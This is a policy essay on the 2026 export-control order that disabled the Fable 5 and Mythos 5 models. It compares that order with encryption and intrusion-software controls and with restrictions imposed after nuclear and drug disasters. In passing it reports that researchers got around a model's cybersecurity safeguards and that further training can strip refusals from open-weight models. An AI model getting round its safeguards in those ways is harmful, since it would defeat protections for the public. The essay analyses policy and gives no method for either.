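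Someone without the key can always try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. From 1992 officials readily approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. Americans could buy 128-bit versions of the same programs, and trying all of those keys would take 2⁸⁸ times as long.

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys in exported software was supposed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) read foreign messages, but a trillion possible keys were few enough for students to search too. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.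 The limit had the same weakness as a fixed compute cap, because computers got faster every year while the threshold stayed the same.

Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. PGP's publishers also printed its source code as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Foreign companies wrote their own software too. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

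The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for source code were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing, which American courts rarely allow. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000, before it ruled again, the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review. Software firms had lobbied hard for the change, and online shopping had given millions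 of people a use for strong encryption.

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that after the June 2026 order, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said earlier attempts to limit software exports, including those on encryption, had generally failed. Girnus is right that anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it. But most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and the controls kept that encryption weak for several years. Intelligence agencies probably read more messages as a result, though outsiders cannot tell how many more, or whether this prevented any harm.

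### Flaws that outlasted the rules

Software around the world still included the weak ciphers long after the law stopped requiring them. When a browser connects to a website, the browser and the server first agree on a cipher. Many servers kept supporting the export versions so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and few administrators remembered that these ciphers were there.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could make them use an export-grade key, even though both supported much stronger ones. Breaking that key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's. Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack that worked against about 8% of the million most popular websites. A third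 attack that relied on export ciphers followed in 2016.

In the inequality, this kind of harm belongs in H₁, the harm that remains under the restriction, rather than in forgone benefits, because the restriction itself had created a new way to attack people, Americans included. An AI rule could do the same if it made developers build a weakness into their systems. For example, the remote shutdown mechanism in the AI Kill Switch Act would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to disable a model that hospitals or banks depended on.

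### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device behaves. European companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists. The new controls covered the systems that create and operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself, because the negotiators knew that security researchers write it too.

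The second part caused problems for security researchers, because a researcher who finds a flaw usually has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015, researchers complained that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague. Google estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan, in which researchers demonstrate flaws for prizes, because the rules there were so complex.

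The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and abandoned the draft. In 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks, and in 2021 the United States issued its rule with broad exceptions. It had taken eight years to write a control that spared defenders. During that time, Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the best known of the companies that had prompted the control, a general licence to export its spyware and did not revoke it until 2016.

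### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order also concerned software that finds flaws in other software. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials, who held a series of meetings at the White House on Friday 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) relays this account from the *Wall Street Journal* and Semafor's report that officials also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5. The suspicion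 came from one unnamed person. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk evaluation.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would now need a licence before any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

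Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality, and the rule covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. Many requests also reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that internal tools and autonomous agents could pass requests from foreign staff to the models without anyone logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because that was the only quick way to exclude every foreign national. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

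### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. Kessler told Congress that the department also doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence decision involves. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

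Export law can apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. It is harder to say whether using Fable 5 involves a "release", because the user types a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

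The government has two possible answers. The first is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, a process called distillation. But export law exempts compiled programs from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct their source code, and according to the Harvard essay, there is no reason to treat distillation differently. The second answer is that some of the model's replies are themselves controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but it would support a control on those replies more easily than a ban on every foreigner's use of the model for any purpose.

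Congress also seems to have doubted the department's power. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. One of the provisions Lutnick cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order applied to Canadians and Britons too. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may not decide whether the department has this power until it sends another such letter.

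### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the loss of trust.

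In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

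Anthropic later tested the claim about severity. It said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger Amazon had reported, and H₀ − H₁ was close to zero. But Anthropic was defending its own product. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who had helped the United States renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read the report. She told the *Washington Examiner* that the output could help someone find flaws and write test scripts, which could then become working demonstrations of an attack. Both defenders and attackers do this every day.

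Anthropic's tests are irrelevant to the suspected Chinese access to Mythos 5. If a hostile group had gained access to the version with fewer safeguards, the government had a much better reason to act quickly, though blocking that group's accounts might have been enough. Officials have not published evidence either way.

Some observers suspected the order had a different motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a contract dispute, the Defense Secretary celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Girnus thought the company had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".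 These suspicions were harder to test because there was no public standard for dangerous capabilities.

### A feared disaster

Officials issued the order because they feared a disaster. Nobody had reported any damage from Fable 5, and Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result. In the OECD's terms, the flaw was at most a hazard. The Associated Press nevertheless called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The order came a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had real victims.

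Restrictions after oil spills and reactor accidents required legislation, but Lutnick already had a legal tool and only had to persuade his colleagues that the risk was serious. After a real AI disaster, a president would probably use the same tool first, because it takes effect the same day. The public would then have the damage as evidence of the danger, whereas in June outsiders had to choose between the word of unnamed officials and that of the company that wanted to sell the product.

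### How the controls ended, and what they cost

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards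 a voluntary industry standard. The technology site Noqta (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic has not said how many. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The product therefore remains slightly less useful to people who were doing nothing wrong, even though the controls have ended.

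Accounts of the shutdown describe the losses to users but do not measure them. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but not all of them necessarily lost much. Each user lost the difference between Fable 5 and the best model still available to them, for about two and a half weeks. That difference was probably close to nothing for someone drafting letters. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would be far more disruptive, but the June case provides little evidence of how much more.

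The order most clearly harmed organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software, since they lost a tool that Anthropic considered better at this than any other model. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. Security researchers had made the same complaint about the Wassenaar rules in 2015. Even American defenders, whom the order did not target, went without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

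Other drawbacks could take years to appear. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign customers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with encryption. A foreign bank that lost a model overnight might reasonably choose one that the US government can't switch off, even if it is worse.

### Hosted models and open weights

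Encryption is a poor precedent for Fable 5. PGP ran on its users' own computers, so neither Zimmermann nor the government could take it back. Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic controlled, and users received only its answers. The developer of a hosted model like this can refuse a particular customer, watch for misuse, add a filter or turn the model off. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off within hours and added a better filter within weeks.

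None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The download doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers, and further training can often remove the refusals that the developer built into the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A government could order American websites to remove a model and American cloud companies to stop running it. This would deter casual users but would not affect copies on a foreign server or in a criminal's office. The largest models do need expensive chips, however, which keeps some people from running them.

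Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. They also found that governments can more easily control a technology that depends on physical assets, such as uranium, than one that consists of information. AI depends on both, because chips are physical and model weights are information. Weights that never leave a guarded data centre are nearly as easy to control as the building, but once somebody publishes or steals them, they become as hard to control as encryption software.

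The June order illustrates the problem. Anthropic said that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and a letter from Lutnick could not have withdrawn K2.7. Strict control of hosted models might even raise H₁ by pushing users towards open models, which have weaker safeguards and nobody watching for misuse.

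Turning off a hosted model does not undo everything. Attackers still know about any flaws they have already found with it, and a rival that has collected enough of its answers can keep training on them.

A restriction on open weights therefore has to come before publication, and American law makes that difficult. Export rules have long exempted public information. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of some advanced models to the export control list but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration then dropped the whole rule.

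A law against publishing model weights could also violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that weights are probably not protected speech, unlike the algorithms behind a model. But they expect that a court would still treat limits on open release as a prior restraint, the same objection the encryption rules faced in 1999. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends that any licensing law include free-speech protections in case weights are protected speech. The government would have a better argument than it did in the encryption cases, because those involved source code that programmers read and discuss with one another, while nobody reads a model's trillion numbers for ideas.

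### What the US government can do now

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Vetting is voluntary under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough in cybersecurity to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

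Ten days later Lutnick sent his letter, and since then companies have had reason to doubt that vetting is optional. OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials cleared a broad release in early July. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

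*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the vetting is voluntary in name only. The think tank worries that a president could favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. It does not object to the power itself, but wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to public disclosure and court review. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls the June order an involuntary approval system in practice. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) makes a more practical complaint, that officials have no standard way to assess a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when they find a problem.

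Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. The administration finished its vetting framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. If a licence had published criteria, developers would at least know what they had to do.

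The Commerce Department has since added to the government's powers over hardware with a November rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule is meant to stop foreign customers from avoiding chip controls by renting machines in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It covers renting hardware, so it probably does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

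For the models themselves, the administration has relied on a nonbinding accord with the leading companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the two sides set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They are also to agree on minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027, a date that *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, attributes to the White House. No court could enforce either deadline, but the Commerce Department could still send a letter to a company that missed one.

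## What have restrictions imposed after accidents cost?

Nobody measured what users lost in the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Economists have tried to measure such losses for nuclear power and medicines, which governments restricted after disasters. The better studies suggest that closing reactors after the Fukushima accident killed more people than the radiation did. Estimates of the losses from reactors that were never built are much larger and much less reliable. None of this research can measure how many disasters the restrictions prevented, and that gap matters more for AI than it did for reactors.

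### How to measure a forgone benefit

Nobody can observe the world without a restriction, so economists who want to measure its forgone benefits have to construct that world. For a closed power station, they estimate how much electricity it would have produced, which other stations would then have run less, and how prices and pollution would have changed. Then they subtract:

forgone benefit = estimated outcome without the restriction − observed outcome with it.

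The outcome of a restriction can be measured in lives, prices or output. To add these together, economists usually put a money value on each death, often several million dollars in a rich country.

Estimates of a restriction's cost are most reliable when it stopped something that was already running, because records show how it ran. It also helps to have a comparison group that the restriction didn't cover, such as the unregulated bacterium in the study of the select-agent rules. Estimates become speculative when a researcher has to guess what people would have built over forty years.

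### Germany's phase-out

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. In response, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors by August and pledged to close the rest by the end of 2022.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes their method. They collected data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 and trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the phase-out.

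Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, even though Germany also built renewables faster. Wholesale prices rose. In the published version of their study, from 2022, Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

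Their 2019 working paper put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of roughly 1,100 extra deaths annually. That is at least a third more than the top of the published range, so quoting it now overstates the loss. The working paper attributed over 70% of the cost to deaths, which implies a value of about $7.6 million per life. A lower value would shrink the total almost in proportion.

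The estimate also depends on what German politicians would have done without Fukushima. A 2002 law had already scheduled the end of nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. If a later government would have reversed that extension anyway, the accident caused only part of the loss. But the data end in 2019, so the estimate excludes any costs from the closures after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Germany still got 55% of its natural gas from Russia.

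*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), published by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths from the extra coal. That is about 1,600 a year since 2011, somewhat above the working paper's figure.

Despite this, most Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey that put support at 81%. He suggests that people can easily picture a reactor accident, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

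### Japan's shutdowns

Japan went further than Germany. All its reactors had stopped by May 2012. Two restarted and ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident affected electricity use and deaths. Utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but much less in others. The economists compared cities and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population. The government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, which makes the effect of price harder to isolate.

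A summary that the Cato Institute published under the same title gives an estimated 1,232 deaths from the accident's evacuation and a projected 130 from its radiation. (Japan's government has since accepted that radiation caused one worker's death from lung cancer.) The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the estimated 1,280 deaths from the shutdown in the cities. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore relies on extending the city estimate to the whole country. If people everywhere had reacted as city residents did, the national figure would be about 4,600. But many rural households heat with kerosene, so they may have reacted less.

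The abstract of the study's journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

Like the deaths in cold homes, the evacuation deaths came from the response to the accident, not from radiation. They included frail patients whom officials hurried out of hospitals and nursing homes. If the evacuation counts as a precaution, precautions caused almost all the deaths on both sides of the comparison. But some people would have received dangerous doses of radiation if they had stayed, and the count of evacuation deaths does not show how many of them the evacuation saved.

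### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

People living near Three Mile Island received less radiation from the accident, on average, than they normally get in two days. Regulation became stricter afterwards, with tougher inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, shut down all five of its working reactors, three at Browns Ferry and two at Sequoyah.

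*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) combined monthly output figures for each TVA plant with air monitor readings and birth records, covering eighteen months before and after the shutdown. Coal plants replaced the lost nuclear power almost megawatt-hour for megawatt-hour. Severnini then compared counties where coal plants increased their output with counties where they did not. In the most polluted counties, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams. He found no clear effect where particle levels stayed below 50 micrograms per cubic metre.

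This effect is surprisingly large, given that smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight by roughly 200 grams and particle levels in these counties had risen by only about ten micrograms. A severe drought had also cut hydroelectric power, which left TVA more dependent on coal than in a normal year.

There were documented safety reasons for the shutdown. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984. At Sequoyah, a TVA contractor concluded that the reactors could not be shut down safely in an accident, and TVA stopped them before government inspectors arrived. Severnini's study measures the harm from stopping these reactors but provides little evidence about the danger of leaving them on.

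The TVA nuclear shutdown shows how much the cost of a restriction depends on what people use instead. Particle levels in the affected counties stayed within the federal limit at the time, 75 micrograms per cubic meter. A stricter limit on coal pollution would have made the shutdown less harmful to babies, though more expensive for TVA's customers.

### The reactors that nobody built

Estimates are much larger when they include plants that might otherwise have been built. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the number of operating reactors grew more slowly, by about 0.3 fewer per country per year. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing plants. Satellite data for 2001–2020 showed cleaner air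 in cities near new nuclear plants, and the researchers used this to calculate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. For all the missing plants, this implies about 318 million years of life lost worldwide.

They warn that this figure "should not be interpreted literally", and there are good reasons not to. Reactors take many years to build, so those that opened just after 1986 had been ordered long before, and Chernobyl cannot have caused the immediate slowdown. The calculation also combines a count of 389 reactors with a pollution estimate for whole plants, many of which have several reactors. That would overstate the loss. But some of the paper's other statistical models give a slowdown about twice as large, which would raise the figure.

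Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame Three Mile Island instead. They compared the United States with a synthetic version of it, a weighted mix of other countries whose reactor building had followed the American path before 1979, and found that the real country had about 200 fewer reactors. They also inferred from patents that the accident had slowed innovation and that reactors would otherwise have become about three times as powerful. In their counterfactual, nuclear power supplies about 94% of the grid, and cleaner air prevents 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020.

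These two papers count many of the same American reactors, so their estimates cannot both be fully right. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing US plants to Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute about 200 to the Three Mile Island accident seven years earlier. Their death tolls also conflict. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the US lost 141 million life years. To match that, each of the 2.3 million people who died by Poberejsky and Gex's estimate would have had to lose about 61 years of life, but air pollution mostly kills old people.

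The table sets these estimates beside the tolls of the accidents.

| Accident | Deaths from the accident | Estimated losses from the response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None known | Birth weight down 134 g in the most polluted TVA counties (Severnini); 2.3 million deaths (Poberejsky and Gex) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months; up to 4,000 projected among the most exposed | 318 million life years (Makarin and colleagues) |
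| Fukushima, 2011 | 1,232 from evacuation; 130 projected from radiation | 1,280 deaths in 21 Japanese cities by 2014 (Neidell and colleagues); €3–8 billion a year in Germany (Jarvis and colleagues) |

The Chernobyl projection comes from a group of United Nations agencies, and some independent estimates that cover all of Europe put the deaths in the tens of thousands. Even so, coal does more damage than nuclear power. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional premature deaths every year.

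The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became nearly four years older on average than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Because utilities were not building replacements, they kept reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and old designs have more accidents. The restriction on new reactors thus raised part of H₁, the harm that remains under the restriction. A cap on training new AI models could do the same if later models would have been safer than the ones people kept using.

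### Did the accidents stop reactor building?

The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Electricity demand had grown by roughly 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, but growth then slowed sharply, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Construction costs were rising too. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) examined seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, so the accident cannot explain why the rise began.

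Poberejsky and Gex accept that about 40% of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island, a figure from earlier research by Hultman and Koomey, but argue that the later cancellations were more drastic. Between 1980 and 1984, utilities abandoned 32 reactors that were already under construction, compared with three before the accident. This is evidence that the accident made matters worse, although high interest rates in the early 1980s also made it expensive to finish a plant.

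The number of operating reactors in the United States rose from 90 in 1985 to 112 in 1990, as reactors already under construction opened. The country has since built Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, from scratch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed them in February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, and they began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned construction in 2017 because of delays and costs.

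Some of these costs come from safety rules, and accidents prompted some of those rules. Makarin and colleagues note that regulators often changed the requirements while a plant was under construction, which forced builders to redo work. The effects of cost and fear on reactor building therefore can't be neatly separated. But the accidents alone can't have stopped reactor building, because construction of Vogtle began after them.

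Italy is the clearest case of an accident ending nuclear power. Its 1987 referendum, held after Chernobyl, led to a ban on new plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the accident "fundamentally delegitimized nuclear energy as a political option" there. France kept opening reactors through the 1990s. China started later and has built its reactors in four to six years each.

Competitors of nuclear power also helped bring about restrictions after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms during that election cycle. Politicians who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear energy, though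 they did not become more concerned about health or clean air in general. An AI disaster would give any industry threatened by AI a similar opportunity to push for restrictions.

### Would an AI disaster set back AI's benefits?

Some people who want AI to advance quickly worry that a disaster could slow it down. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that one large accident in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could undermine public trust and stall innovation. The full version, in Just Security (2025), says that a slowdown would delay drug discovery, reduce economic growth and let China overtake the United States.

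The article cites statistical work that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and Chernobyl with a drop of more than 90% in countries' likelihood of building reactors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figures describe what happened after each accident and include a slump that had already begun.

The argument also works with smaller numbers. If an accident causes even part of the loss, the benefits lost to a backlash count as part of the accident's harm, and a precaution that prevents a disaster protects the technology as well as the public. CNAS uses this reasoning to support a modest programme of government testing, a central system for reporting AI incidents and plans for responding to a crisis with industry. It opposes heavy rules based on "speculative fears". Someone who expected a worse disaster could use the same reasoning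 to defend much stricter rules, because more would be lost.

The comparison may also overstate how much people would be willing to give up. Germans who lost nuclear power still had electricity, and most would not have noticed that its source had changed. People who use an AI model at work would notice its absence immediately, so they would probably resist a long shutdown more strongly.

### Drug law after thalidomide

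A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs or other severe damage. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

The United States largely avoided the birth defects caused by thalidomide. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence. The United States had about 17 known cases, mostly from samples that doctors had handed out, compared with about 5,000 in West Germany. At the West German rate, the larger American population would have had more than 15,000.

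This is a rare case in which the disaster a restriction prevented is visible, because it happened in countries without the restriction. The benefit of an AI restriction would be visible in the same way only if some countries adopted it and others did not, and if the harm stayed within borders. A pandemic or a computer worm would also reach countries with strict rules.

Congress nevertheless changed the law in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, so he had a bill ready when news of thalidomide's harm arrived. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, not only that it was safe. They also required the FDA to approve each drug before it could be sold. Previously, a company could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected. The effectiveness requirement mostly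 addressed a different problem from thalidomide, which was unsafe and which the existing law had already kept off the American market.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. Because the market kept growing, the model predicted that companies would continue to introduce about 40 new drugs a year, but they introduced about 16. Peltzman found that the drugs that reached the market were not noticeably better than before. He estimated that patients lost far more by missing out on useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect on them was like a tax of 5–10% on their drug purchases.

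Other causes may also have reduced the number of new drugs. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, and the decline had begun before the law took effect. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American output per dollar therefore fell to about half of what it would have been at the British rate of decline. The law may well have caused that difference, but Peltzman's method attributes the whole fall to it.

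Another reply is that many of the lost drugs would have been worthless. The amendments also applied to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 of these products and found 1,051 ineffective. Patients who took the ineffective ones had wasted their money, and some had gone without a treatment that worked.

Peltzman's assumption that doctors would soon stop prescribing a drug that did not work is often too optimistic. In the 1980s, doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats. In a placebo-controlled trial published in 1989, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, against 3.0% of those on the placebo. Doctors had not noticed the extra deaths because heart patients often die anyway. The 1962 rules did not prevent this harm, since the FDA had approved both drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. But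 the rules had made controlled trials routine, and it took a controlled trial to reveal the harm.

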